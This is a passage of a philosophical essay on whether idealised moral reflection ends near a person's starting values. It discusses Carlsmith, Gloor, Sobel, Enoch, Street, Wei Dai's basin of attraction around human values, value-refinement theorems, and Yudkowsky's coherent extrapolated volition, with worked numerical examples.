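Beaulieu (1997) answers the objection about authority by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. Even a tactless woman may want to become kinder, and an empathetic adviser would then serve an ideal she already has. An empathetic endpoint would be close to the priorities she listed before reflecting if that ideal was near the top, but far from them if she never had it.

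### Facts have to be presented somehow

David Velleman argued in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that a person's response to facts depends on how she represents them. The same fact can appear in a sentence, a picture or a graph, and she may react differently to each. Presenting her with all the facts vividly therefore doesn't determine a single set of desires.

*On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano even though he knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means, he would donate it. He already has the relevant facts, so only their vividness changes. But he could also vividly imagine playing the piano every evening for thirty years, and the facts don't determine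 how much attention he should give each picture.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, suggests the best reply, although he is answering a different critic. He thinks an adviser needs an accurate impression of what each option would be like for the person who lives it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote of a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual. This requirement singles out one way of representing the piano, by how owning and playing it would actually feel.

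The reply works less well for the malaria donation. The lives Denny would save aren't his own, so an accurate preview of his future could leave them out almost entirely. If he also previews those lives from the inside, he needs a great deal of empathy, which brings back Rosati's objection. How far Denny ends up from where he started depends on which preview he gets, so whoever prepared it would have a good deal of influence over the result.

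### Why not stay with actual desires?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges subjectivists, who think that a person's desires make things good for her, to explain why they should appeal to improved desires at all. Enoch compares desires to a watch. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a flat battery can make the reading wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no reason to check. In the same way, he argues, it makes sense to improve desires only if they are meant to detect a value that is already there.

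That leaves the subjectivist with two unattractive options. She can rely on actual desires, which Enoch thinks gives hopeless verdicts, or she can idealise and give up subjectivism. She might defend idealising on the grounds that idealised desires match our judgements about what is good for people. Enoch replies that many theories could be built to match those judgements, so a theory needs further support. She might also point out that people already try to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in independent facts about value. He is less critical of philosophers who openly aim to revise the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel notes that many prominent idealisers do this.

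Sobel's own answer uses an ice-cream test. To find out which flavour someone likes best, testers clean her palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They don't need to know in advance which flavour is her favourite. The facts they are trying to get at concern what each flavour tastes like. A desire that rests on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. The subjectivist can therefore prefer informed desires without believing in a value that exists independently of desires.

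If Sobel is right, idealisation is justified in correcting a person's picture of her options, but not in improving her character or tidying up her desires. An adviser idealised only this far would probably end closer to the person's current priorities than one who met Smith's standard. But Sobel concedes that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast, and his example of first kisses suggests that it often can't.

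Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel also discusses, relies only on people's actual intrinsic desires, the things they want for their own sake. If a woman marries her high-school sweetheart and is miserable, he takes her disappointment as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for that marriage. This avoids idealisation, but it lets her deny that she ever had the desire, like the man who dropped his loyalty to his country and said it had never really mattered.

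Enoch and other critics suspect idealisers of choosing their procedure to get the answers they already believe. Sobel finds this suspicion implausible because nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. The same ignorance limits what ideal-advisor theories can tell us about whether reflection ends near its starting values, because the endpoint they define has never been observed.

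### Carlsmith's doubts about idealised values

Carlsmith's essay examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after some process of idealisation, which had been something like his own best guess. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imagined robot whose one goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular place in its design. Engineers could make Clippy more intelligent and better informed without changing that goal. Human beliefs, habits and desires are too entangled for this. Nobody can hold a person's values fixed while improving the rest of her, because on this view her values are whatever the process produces.

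Full information might also require a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he can't explain to the original Joe. The original Joe can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

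Armstrong's measure of distance can't be used to determine how far galaxy Joe has moved, because it requires Joe to score both worlds by his current values, and he can't score a world he doesn't understand. Galaxy Joe says the machines are "kind of like happiness". If he is right, he may still be pursuing something Joe cares about now. Otherwise, he may be about as far from Joe as Clippy is.

Idealisation can also be *indeterminate*, meaning that equally good versions of it give different answers. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would make him an egoist too. He ends far from his current priorities if full information includes reading the novel, but may stay near them if it doesn't. After reading it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, even if it had brainwashed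 him. Excluding outside optimisation pressure doesn't solve the problem, because he could come across the book without anyone having picked it out for him.

To specify a fully informed version of a person, somebody has to decide what that person should read. Facts about the world don't seem to settle this, or how much weight the person should give to simple principles. The person's current attitudes might settle it, but they may conflict, and treating them as the final authority means they could never be mistaken. The remaining option is to ask what the person's idealised self would choose, which is circular because the choice is about how to idealise the person. The idealised self's approval after the fact proves very little. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led her to care about paperclips.

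Carlsmith also finds the view too *passive*. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. The view now implies only that she should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation, which doesn't help her decide. At some point she has to choose without looking up the answer. In another essay, Carlsmith worries that if the truth is defined as whatever an inquiry ends up concluding, the inquiry could reach any conclusion, even that we should maximise bricks, and that conclusion would be correct.

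Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and that their idealised selves are advisers they can overrule. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. How close people stay to their starting values is therefore partly their choice. Someone who refuses to follow any version of herself that has moved too far will stay near her current priorities, but only because her refusal keeps her there.

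An idealiser could answer much of this by accepting some indeterminacy, as Carlsmith suggests. His possible selves might disagree about many things, but almost none of them would want to torture cats or fill the universe with helium. It then makes sense to judge closeness to the starting values one value at a time. If a person stayed kind on nearly every route of reflection and patriotic on half of them, they would have fairly good reason to expect to remain kind, even if the routes had no single endpoint.

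### An emperor with nothing to correct

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer and knows exactly what the suffering is like for them. An ideal adviser could tell him how to torture more effectively but could find no error in his desire to do it.

Sharon Street accepts that such a person is possible. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she defends the view that normative truth depends on a person's practical standpoint, roughly their outlook as someone who already values things. She takes a person's reasons to be the ones they would recognise if their existing judgements about reasons were coherent. Caligula's judgements are already coherent, so on her view he has reason to torture.

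Many people find it absurd to call Caligula's motive a "reason". According to a comment on a blog post by exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that readers should set aside certain intuitions about language. People may object because of how they use the word, without having found anything Caligula has overlooked. Even if his motive does give him a reason, everyone else still has reason to stop him.

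Caligula ends exactly where he began, so he is a case of closeness. A kind and equally coherent woman would also stay where she began, so the two would never agree. They are like Ana and Ben in the top row of the earlier table, but much further apart.

Yet Caligula is weak evidence that real people stay close to their priorities. Gibbard gave him coherent values from the start, so reflection had nothing to change. Kelly and McGrath similarly imagined a person who keeps an abhorrent judgement through reflective equilibrium. A real tyrant probably also wants his children to love him and resents being treated unfairly, and reflecting on either might change his mind.

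Values that are coherent at one moment don't necessarily stay close to where they started, either. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes an interpretation, considered by Street, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday, he bitterly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. On this interpretation, what counts as close to his priorities depends on whether we use the ones he has on Monday or on Tuesday.

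### Convergence and the moral truth

Smith would deny that Caligula is fully rational. He thinks that when people talk about reasons, they presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things for any situation. If Caligula could reason perfectly and still want to torture, no one would have reasons in Smith's sense. Smith is optimistic about such agreement because moral argument has often produced it, and because many stubborn disagreements involve people who haven't thought freely or for long.

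If Smith is right, some people's moral reflection must end far from the values they start with. Caligula and the kind woman, like Ana and Ben, start so far apart that they can agree only if at least one of them changes a lot. Smith presumably expects Caligula to change, but convergence alone doesn't guarantee that.

Forethought isn't convinced that past moral agreement means further reflection would bring everyone to the same view. Much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values, but this may be a single trend that could have gone differently, for instance if China had industrialised first. These values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because countries adopted them to trade and avoid war.

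Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Forethought argues that if they are right, the correct moral view is probably strange, even alien, to most people. Reflection that found it would then take most people far from their current priorities, although they would be more likely to agree with each other. But a realist could instead hold that people's considered judgements are already mostly reliable, in which case finding the truth might require only modest corrections.

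It also matters whether moral beliefs motivate people to act. On "internalist" views, someone who comes to believe that stealing is wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated not to steal. Forethought points out that people might then avoid learning moral truths that would require too much sacrifice. On "externalist" views, a person can accept a moral truth without being motivated to act on it. For example, a persuasive book about poverty might convince someone that she should give away half her income but hardly change her priorities, so that she still puts a comfortable retirement first.

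If there is no independent moral truth and morality depends on what people would want after reflection, Forethought expects morality to be closer to what they already want, but it also expects different people to be less likely to agree. One would expect both if most people were a little like Caligula in having nothing outside their own outlook to correct it.

### Free parameters and dividing lines

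Forethought's case against agreement rests largely on what it calls free parameters, choices that facts and consistency leave open. People have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and exactly how the value of a good falls as someone gets more of it. Even a difference over that rate of decline can divide people who agree on everything else.

Suppose two people agree that extra goods matter less to someone who already has plenty. One values a person's *x* units of goods at √*x*, and the other at ln(1 + *x*). They can give 100 units to one person and nothing to another, or 16 units to each.

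| | 100 and 0 | 16 and 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √*x* | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 4.6 | 5.7 |

One person prefers to give everything to one recipient, and another prefers to share. Both are consistent and have their facts right. Forethought thinks that people who start with different intuitions are unlikely to agree on every question like this after reflection.

Forethought expects that advanced AI could eventually let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. This would provide excellent evidence about whether one person's reflections would agree with each other, but it wouldn't give different people a reason to agree. Many people might also ignore the results. Forethought imagines a man buying his partner a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he could no longer justify putting his partner's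 interests ahead of a stranger's. He would probably buy the present anyway. People who ignore the conclusions they would reach on reflection will act on something close to their current priorities, whatever those conclusions are.

People may not need to agree to get most of what they want. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies. Each group gets a future close to its ideal.

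*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, a forum post, also argues against expecting general agreement, but gives reality a larger role in limiting where people can end up. It defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible, as judged from that position. A view that depends on a factual mistake is unlikely to be one. For instance, if markets are the right solution to some problem, a government that pays attention will eventually abandon the alternatives.

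Consistency rules out further positions. The post's example is a dispute between two ancient Confucian philosophers. Mencius held that people are fundamentally good, and Xunzi that they are fundamentally bad. Confucians use rites to move people away from their natural tendencies and towards an ideal. As the post presents Xunzi's reasoning, using rites this way makes sense if those tendencies are bad. If they are good, it makes more sense to drop the rites and let people follow their nature, which the post labels the Taoist position for convenience. Someone who thinks that people are good but need the rites, or that they are bad but the rites are irrelevant, holds views that fit poorly together.

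That leaves two stable positions, and the author suspects that a person's deeper preferences may determine which one they reach. Someone who prizes self-expression above almost everything would be unlikely to end as a Confucian, and someone who prizes perfection would be unlikely to end as a Taoist. On this view, a person's deepest commitments stay the same, but the views built on them may change completely. A man who ranks the rites first and self-expression second could therefore change his views a great deal if he found that the two conflicted and that he cared more about self-expression.

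The author doubts that any argument would persuade every possible mind, and so expects more than one endpoint. Some people might conclude that life's joys outweigh its sorrows and want a universe full of flourishing. Others might care so much about preventing suffering that they would prefer a universe without life. The author accepts that all the serious competitors today may be heading toward the same endpoint, but guesses that people are close to the dividing lines between endpoints.

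If that guess is right, some people would end up far from the values they started with. Suppose two endpoints lie 60 points apart and two people with almost identical values start on opposite sides of the line between them. Their movements must add up to nearly 60 points, so at least one of them must move about 30, three times the tolerance used for Ana and Ben. The author gives no measurements to support the guess, and nobody yet knows where such lines are or how many people have values near them.

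## Choosing how to reflect and which convictions to protect

Someone who starts near a dividing line between two endpoints may reach either one, depending on how she reflects. Lukas Gloor examines this choice of method in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a series arguing against moral realism. He imagines a person with unlimited time and help who has to design her own reflection.

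### Designing a reflection

Gloor splits a reflection procedure into an environment (the options a person has) and a strategy (how she uses them). In his favourite environment, she lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion on a lake, while the outside world stands still. A well-meaning superintelligent adviser answers her questions as neutrally as it can. She can talk to simulated historical figures, study how other people's reflections ended, and run experiments on copies of herself. Two copies might read the same philosophers in different orders, and another might grow up poor or feel emotions no human has felt. The copies write up what they learned, and she can let one of them choose her values. At the end, she or that copy gives the adviser a precise statement of values.

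This environment leaves almost everything to her, including when to stop. Gloor also describes a much stricter one, in which the adviser asks a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and uses her answers to sort her into a type, as in a personality quiz. Its designers could make sure that no set of answers led to fanaticism, but they would also have fixed every possible endpoint in advance.

Strategies for reflection range from *conservative* to *open-minded*. Someone with a conservative strategy guards some of her opinions against drift, and Gloor calls these opinions *convictions*. At the extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and gains nothing from reflecting. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. Her strategy must become more conservative as she nears the end, because the reflection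 has to produce an answer. Most people would mix the two, guarding their views on some questions and leaving others open.

A guard is the kind of anchor that kept the random walker near her starting point. In Gloor's mansion, a woman might, for example, guard a conviction by asking the adviser for a reply to every objection, refusing to let a copy with altered emotions speak for her, or stopping as soon as she felt the conviction weaken.

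### One question under two strategies

Nadia is unsure about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people should exist and who they should be. Gloor thinks the usual moral principles don't settle these questions. Giving people what they want is a good answer for a fixed group, but we can't use the wants of people who don't exist yet to decide how many of them there should be, or which ones. Some possible people would be very grateful to exist, while others would be happy but think it no loss if they had never been born.

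Suppose Nadia has 100 units of money to give away. Before reflecting, she writes down that she would spend 65 on relieving the suffering of people who will exist anyway and 35 on helping additional happy people come into existence. She then reads two memoirs. One author is deeply grateful to have been born, and if Nadia read his book first, she would move 30 units away from relief. The other is happy but wouldn't have minded never existing, and if Nadia read her book first, she would move 30 units towards relief. Gloor mentions a model of deliberation in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they bring their views into balance, so suppose the book she reads second moves her only half as far. Suppose also that if Nadia guards her starting view, each book moves her a fifth as far as it otherwise would.

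| Nadia's strategy | Units for relief, grateful author first | Units for relief, other author first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-minded | 50 | 80 |
| Guarded | 62 | 68 |

By the 10-point tolerance used for Ana and Ben, the guarded Nadia stays close to her priorities and reaches similar endpoints on both routes, while the open-minded Nadia does neither.

While Nadia was guarding her view, no pair of books this strong could have moved her more than 9 units. Even if both had argued against relief, the first would have taken away 6 units and the second 3. She could have predicted from her strategy alone, before opening either book, that she would end within 10 units of her start. Gloor similarly says that people who guard convictions know in advance which way their reflection will go. The small change in the bottom row therefore reflects her guarding, and it is almost no evidence of how robust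 her values would be without it.

Real convictions are less mechanical than this. A commenter on Gloor's essay couldn't see how to form one, since a persuasive argument might always come along later. He could think only of hard-coding something that stopped him from hearing or thinking about such arguments, which seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that he meant something much weaker, little more than whatever makes a person very confident that she won't change her mind. Occasionally she will be wrong. She mainly wants to avoid changing her mind for reasons she wouldn't endorse. Gloor imagines joining a community where liking beetroot is cool and being pressured until he really does like it. He wouldn't much mind that, but he would mind if the same thing happened to his moral convictions.

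A person who holds a conviction is partly predicting where her reflection will end and partly guarding against changing her mind. If the conviction survives, it may have done so because the prediction was right or because the guard worked. In Gloor's environment, Nadia could find out which by sending 100 copies of herself to read without any guard. If 90 came back near 65, she would have learned something about her values. If they came back scattered between 50 and 80, she would know that the guard had been keeping her near 65. Nobody can run this test yet, so when a real person's convictions last through years of thought, it is hard to know why.

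### Why neither extreme suits most people

Gloor's main argument against protecting every conviction is historical. Moral attitudes have changed enormously, and many intelligent, decent people failed to notice moral catastrophes going on around them. Unless philosophy has already gone as far as it can, more surprises are likely. But Gloor also offers a counterexample in the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who already favoured equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts in the late 18th century. Moral attitudes two centuries later are fairly close to Bentham's, though very far from those of his average contemporary. How far good reflection would move people probably varies just as much.

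Staying open about everything is difficult because a person has to make judgement calls before reflection can begin. If Nadia reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her views, but if she brings friends, her choice of friends will influence her. Without rivals to impress, she might think more carefully, or she might adopt values she could never live by in ordinary life. Because the outside world is standing still, nobody in it needs rescuing. Gloor suspects that people in this position would be less likely to build their identity around an urgent cause, and that reflecting would feel more like writing a long-planned novel than like a mission.

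Gloor asks why someone who is qualified to decide how to reflect shouldn't also settle some moral questions at the same stage. Most people have had far more practice with kindness and cruelty than with designing virtual-reality experiments on themselves. This is a good argument against complete openness, but it doesn't show that early convictions are reliable. Gloor concedes that human fallibility counts against forming convictions now as well as against expecting too much from a long reflection.

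Some of the dangers Gloor lists involve outside optimisation pressure. An attacker could simulate Nadia's reflection in advance to learn how to influence it. Or Nadia might ask the adviser to search for arguments that persuade a lot of people. Gloor imagines such a search finding a candy so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like being convinced by a candy-centred morality. The search selects for whatever changes minds, whether or not it helps Nadia reason well, so a person can break the hypothesis's condition about outside steering by accident, even when she controls the whole procedure.

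Gloor thinks a person has good reason to form some convictions early if she might otherwise drift in ways she would regret, and the views at stake are too important to her to expose to that risk. She also has good reason if she can't help being convinced and knows the alternatives well enough to argue for them as their supporters would. A bad reason is the belief that rational agents must have a precise utility function. Gloor is just as critical of some reasons for waiting. A person may keep putting off a decision because every option feels a bit arbitrary, but that feeling may never go away unless she practises forming views. She has a better reason to wait if she suspects that her picture of the options is badly incomplete.

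This advice rests on Gloor's view that people only partly discover their idealised values. He agrees with Carlsmith that they also have to create them. If values only had to be discovered, a person should stay open until she found hers. Gloor compares the moral options to mountains behind fog. If the fog clears and there is a single mountain, moral realism is true. If there are several, it makes no sense to ask which is the correct one, just as marathon runners and sprinters can both be athletically fit.

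Someone who already has firm moral convictions would lose something by setting them aside to look for better ones. Gloor argues that this loss would be as bad as missing the moral truth, because in either case what matters to her is a set of considerations she finds worth building her life around, whether or not everyone else would agree about them. The argument assumes that she sees her options correctly. Gloor compares moral views to hills, and admits that what look like separate hills might be the outskirts of one huge mountain. If Nadia is wrong in this way, protecting her convictions will make it harder for her to find out.

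### Wei Dai's question about a broad basin

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, asks in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether people who begin with distorted values would still end up with the right ones. Wei Dai was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had written about "corrigible" systems, which try to serve their overseer's preferences. Christiano argued that such a system needn't understand those preferences perfectly at first, because it would know that the overseer wants its understanding to improve. A range of nearby starting points, called a broad basin of attraction, would then lead to the same place. Wei Dai points out that the overseer could be wrong about her own values. She and the system would then reach the right values only if those values also had a broad basin of attraction.

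He is particularly worried about bad *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to change them. His examples include having no interest in arguments against one's moral beliefs, being willing to coerce people who disagree, and giving social status to those who sound certain. Many powerful people also choose advisers who reinforce what they already think. Someone can correct an ordinary moral mistake through reflection if she hears the right argument, but these meta-preferences keep her from hearing it.

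A lack of interest in counter-arguments looks a lot like one of Gloor's guards. Gloor would say that a conviction can still change through a process its owner endorses. But a person who dislikes being challenged will endorse very few such processes, and her closed mind could feel to her exactly like a well-founded conviction, so asking what she endorses doesn't show which of the two she has.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that a broad basin probably exists for those who are careful enough, although it may be wide in some dimensions and very narrow in others. He pictures a system that tries to work out values roughly as humans do, checking its reasoning for mistakes using its current best guess about what counts as a mistake. If it starts close enough to good standards, it could remove mistakes faster than it adds them.

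A toy calculation shows how much depends on those standards. Suppose a reasoner starts with 100 mistakes and adds 5 in every round of reflection. If she finds and removes 20 per cent of her mistakes each round, the total falls towards 25. If her standards are so poor that she finds only 2 per cent, it rises towards 250. Demski thinks people are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular values, and that they can check the principles by seeing which are useful in practice. That seems right for principles about predicting the world, but it is less clear what practical test would show Nadia that she had made a mistake about creating happy people.

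Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how the risks from AI are affected by bad meta-preferences and by the methods of philosophy, and he called that a generous overestimate. One commenter was more hopeful and thought that all of Dai's examples were errors that contact with reality would expose. The commenter also reported that the AI researcher Nate Soares expects different ways of deliberating to converge, but hadn't had the chance to ask Soares why.

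Another commenter argued that any basin must come from a preference for simplicity. When a person discovers that two of her values conflict and drops one, she has a simpler set. This preference is much like the bonus for systematicity in the computer model of reflective equilibrium, and the slave-owner's case showed that it can lead someone to drop a decent judgement as easily as a cruel one. A preference for simplicity might therefore lead many people to the same values, whether or not those values are good.

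Like the agreement that Smith expects, a broad basin would count against the view that reflection ends near the values it starts from, because people who start near the basin's edge would end up far from their starting values.

Gloor also replied to Wei Dai's post, saying he knows of no way to pick out a person's "true values" except as the values she would reach, fairly reliably, by reflecting in the way she most endorses. Without a basin, the phrase would refer to nothing. Another commenter took the opposite view, that deep preferences must already be noticeable in a person if they are real. The hypothesis about closeness doesn't depend on who is right, because it compares the endpoint with the priorities a person wrote down. In the open-minded row of the table, Nadia has moved 15 units on either route, even if she has no true view about population ethics.

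Nobody can copy a person and rerun her reflection, so Gloor suggested holding moral reflection retreats. Organisers would survey the participants thoroughly beforehand and study how they form convictions and design their reflection strategies. They would then state their hypotheses, run another retreat, and check whether clusters in the initial survey correlate with people's eventual views.

The study would be useful, but a strong correlation between starting points and endpoints wouldn't show that people end near where they started. In the earlier example, Ana moved from 20 to 60 and Ben from 80 to 20. Their starting points predicted their endpoints perfectly, yet both ended far from where they began. The organisers would have to measure each person's movement directly. They would also need to ask in advance which opinions people intended to guard, or they might mistake guarded opinions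 for stable values.

### When refining one's values pays

Decision theorists have long known that, under certain conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for thinking about one's values. They model such thinking as *refinement*, in which an agent divides an option she has been treating as a single thing into more specific versions.

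Suppose Nadia values "fund relief" at 10 and her best alternative at 8. She has never considered whether she cares more about treating pain in the dying or depression in the young. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that, on reflection, she would find she values both at 10, and a 50 per cent chance that she would find she values one at 14 and the other at 6. If she funds relief without reflecting, the money is equally likely to go to either, so the average is 10 in both cases. If she reflects first, she can pick the one worth 14 if they differ, which raises her expected result by 2, to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12.

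In general, if *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she would give the two versions, and *q* is the probability she would then give to the first if she took the undivided option, the result is

E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂] = her current value for the option.

The proof needs two main assumptions. The value she currently gives the option must equal the value she expects to give it after refining, and she must think the versions might differ in value.

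The inequality leaves out the cost of thinking. London and Mohseni show that when every refinement has the same cost and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, a person should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If Nadia expects gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 from her first three refinements, and each costs 0.8, she should make two and stop, for an expected net gain of 1.4.

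The first assumption, that she expects no change on average, only rules out a shift that she can predict. She can still end up far from where she started, just as the random walker can, who also expects, on average, to be where she is now.

London and Mohseni also keep the agent near her priorities by restricting what refinement can do. In their account, it adds precision to commitments she already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform her preferences. The woman who widened her idea of honesty to rule out misleading silences fits the model fairly well, but a religious convert doesn't. The theorem also measures the gain by the values the agent holds afterwards. If reflection had replaced Nadia's values instead of sharpening them, a gain of 2 by her new standards need not be a gain by her old ones. The result counts against guarding every opinion, but it doesn't address Gloor's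 worry about unwanted drift, because the model leaves such drift out.

Refinement can also let a person keep two commitments that seemed to conflict. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might see only two options, telling a friend a painful truth or staying silent. If she considers different ways of telling him, she may find one that is both more honest and kinder than silence, and then she needn't decide which value matters more. London and Mohseni prove that she has some chance of finding such an option as long as she can't rule such options out, though she may well find none.

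The same can happen between people. In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Both get what they wanted without either's values moving towards the other's. The results for two people assume that they share beliefs about what refinement might reveal. They also don't apply to contests such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

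### Choosing an outlook to live with

People sometimes choose an outlook partly because they would be happier with it. B. Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors published a theory of such choices in 2021, in which a person chooses each day which worldview to hold the next day. They conjectured that people who are reluctant to change would still end up with a pure worldview instead of a mixture. Liu (2026) shows in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences* that the conjecture is false.

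Liu's simplest example has two worldviews and three actions. For instance, suppose Helen is half devout and half secular. She can enter a convent, leave the church, or compromise by going to services now and then.

| Worldview | Enter the convent | Leave the church | Compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devout | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Secular | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Half and half | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Helen prefers the compromise today. If she became fully devout, she would enter the convent and enjoy it at 1, but her present self scores that life at −1. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to her present worldview when she judges her future. Converting is then worth

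(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

per period, against 0 for the compromise. If λ is below 1/2, she adopts one of the pure worldviews in a single step and keeps it. If λ is above 1/2, she compromises forever. (At exactly 1/2, either can happen.) Changing costs her nothing, and she foresees what her later selves will do but can't bind them.

With *n* worldviews, each scoring its own favourite action at 1 and every rival's at −*M*, an agent who starts with an equal mixture has the threshold

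λ = *n* / ((*n* − 1)(1 + *M*)).

In Helen's case, *n* = 2 and *M* = 3, so the threshold is 1/2. If each side rated the other's choice at −9, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and even a fairly flexible person would keep her mixed outlook.

A mixed outlook can persist without staying close to where it began. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that Helen's devout share stays between 25 and 75 per cent. Liu works out one possible pattern of behaviour for λ = 2/3, with three basins of attraction. People whose devout share is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent move to an even mixture, and everyone outside that range moves to the nearer pure worldview. Two people who start only one percentage point apart, at 62 and 63 per cent, would therefore end at 50 and 100 per cent.

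The weight λ is similar to the faithfulness weight in the model of reflective equilibrium. At λ = 0, the agent adopts whichever outlook offers the most satisfaction, whatever she thinks of it now, while at λ = 1 she can keep any mixture she starts with. Helen compares how different lives would feel and how they look to her today, but she never weighs an argument for or against religion. The model therefore describes one of the internal pressures on a person who is reflecting and leaves out the reasoning.

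Helen's lasting mixture also depends on an exact tie, because both of her worldviews score the compromise at 0. Liu proves that if each action she might choose has a single worldview that values it most, she always ends up with a pure outlook for any λ below 1. (This assumes that the model has a stable pattern of behaviour, which isn't guaranteed.) But the move may take a very long time. Suppose λ is 0.75, Helen values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, and changes of up to 0.0001 in the scores break the tie. Liu's formula then gives at most about a 2 per cent chance that she abandons the compromise within 20 years. Her mixture of beliefs may shift during that time while her actions stay the same.

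## Extrapolated volition and drift by small approved steps

Helen could foresee what her later selves would do, so she could refuse to become them. Someone who considers only the next change to her values may approve each one as an improvement and still end up with values she would have rejected at the start. This worry comes up most often in debates about a 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI system should try to do.

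### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for such a system that doesn't require its programmers to know the right moral rules already. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, is for box B. Yudkowsky's system would work out the volition of all humanity, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed strongly enough.

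Telling Fred about box B doesn't change his priorities, since he wanted the diamond all along. The clause about the people we wished we were also brings in meta-preferences. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the system extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. If Fred's belief about hatred was near the top of his priorities, he stays close to his starting values, like the tactless woman who already wished to be kinder.

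Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be hard to rely on. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that a man has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the man as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

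Spread includes path dependence, so different runs of the extrapolation would not agree for a person with a lot of spread. Yudkowsky's distance is less useful for judging closeness, because it measures how hard a change is to explain rather than how much of the old values it removes. A believer who would give up her faith on hearing one short argument is only a short distance from atheism, but she would lose her first priority. Galaxy Joe's mirror-like machines are a very long distance from Joe, but they might serve something he already cares about. Armstrong's measure of what the original values would lose is closer to what the hypothesis needs.

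At first Yudkowsky proposed giving wishes less influence the further they were from people's present selves, which would keep the outcome closer to present values. Wishes to make something happen would lose influence faster than wishes to prevent something. For example, if people's very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

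Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rule made the system too sluggish, because people would find it very hard to agree on large improvements to the programmers' first design. He now treated the rule as a feature that humanity might choose for itself, and would include it in the starting procedure only if it didn't cause that problem. He still wanted some limit, and could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition only if the reason for doing so was comprehensible.

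He also doesn't promise that every run would reach the same result. Different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent results, and he jokes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect which one humanity reaches. He accepts this as long as each result is a good place to live. If the extrapolation turns out too chaotic, the system should shut down visibly and safely instead of acting on a guess.

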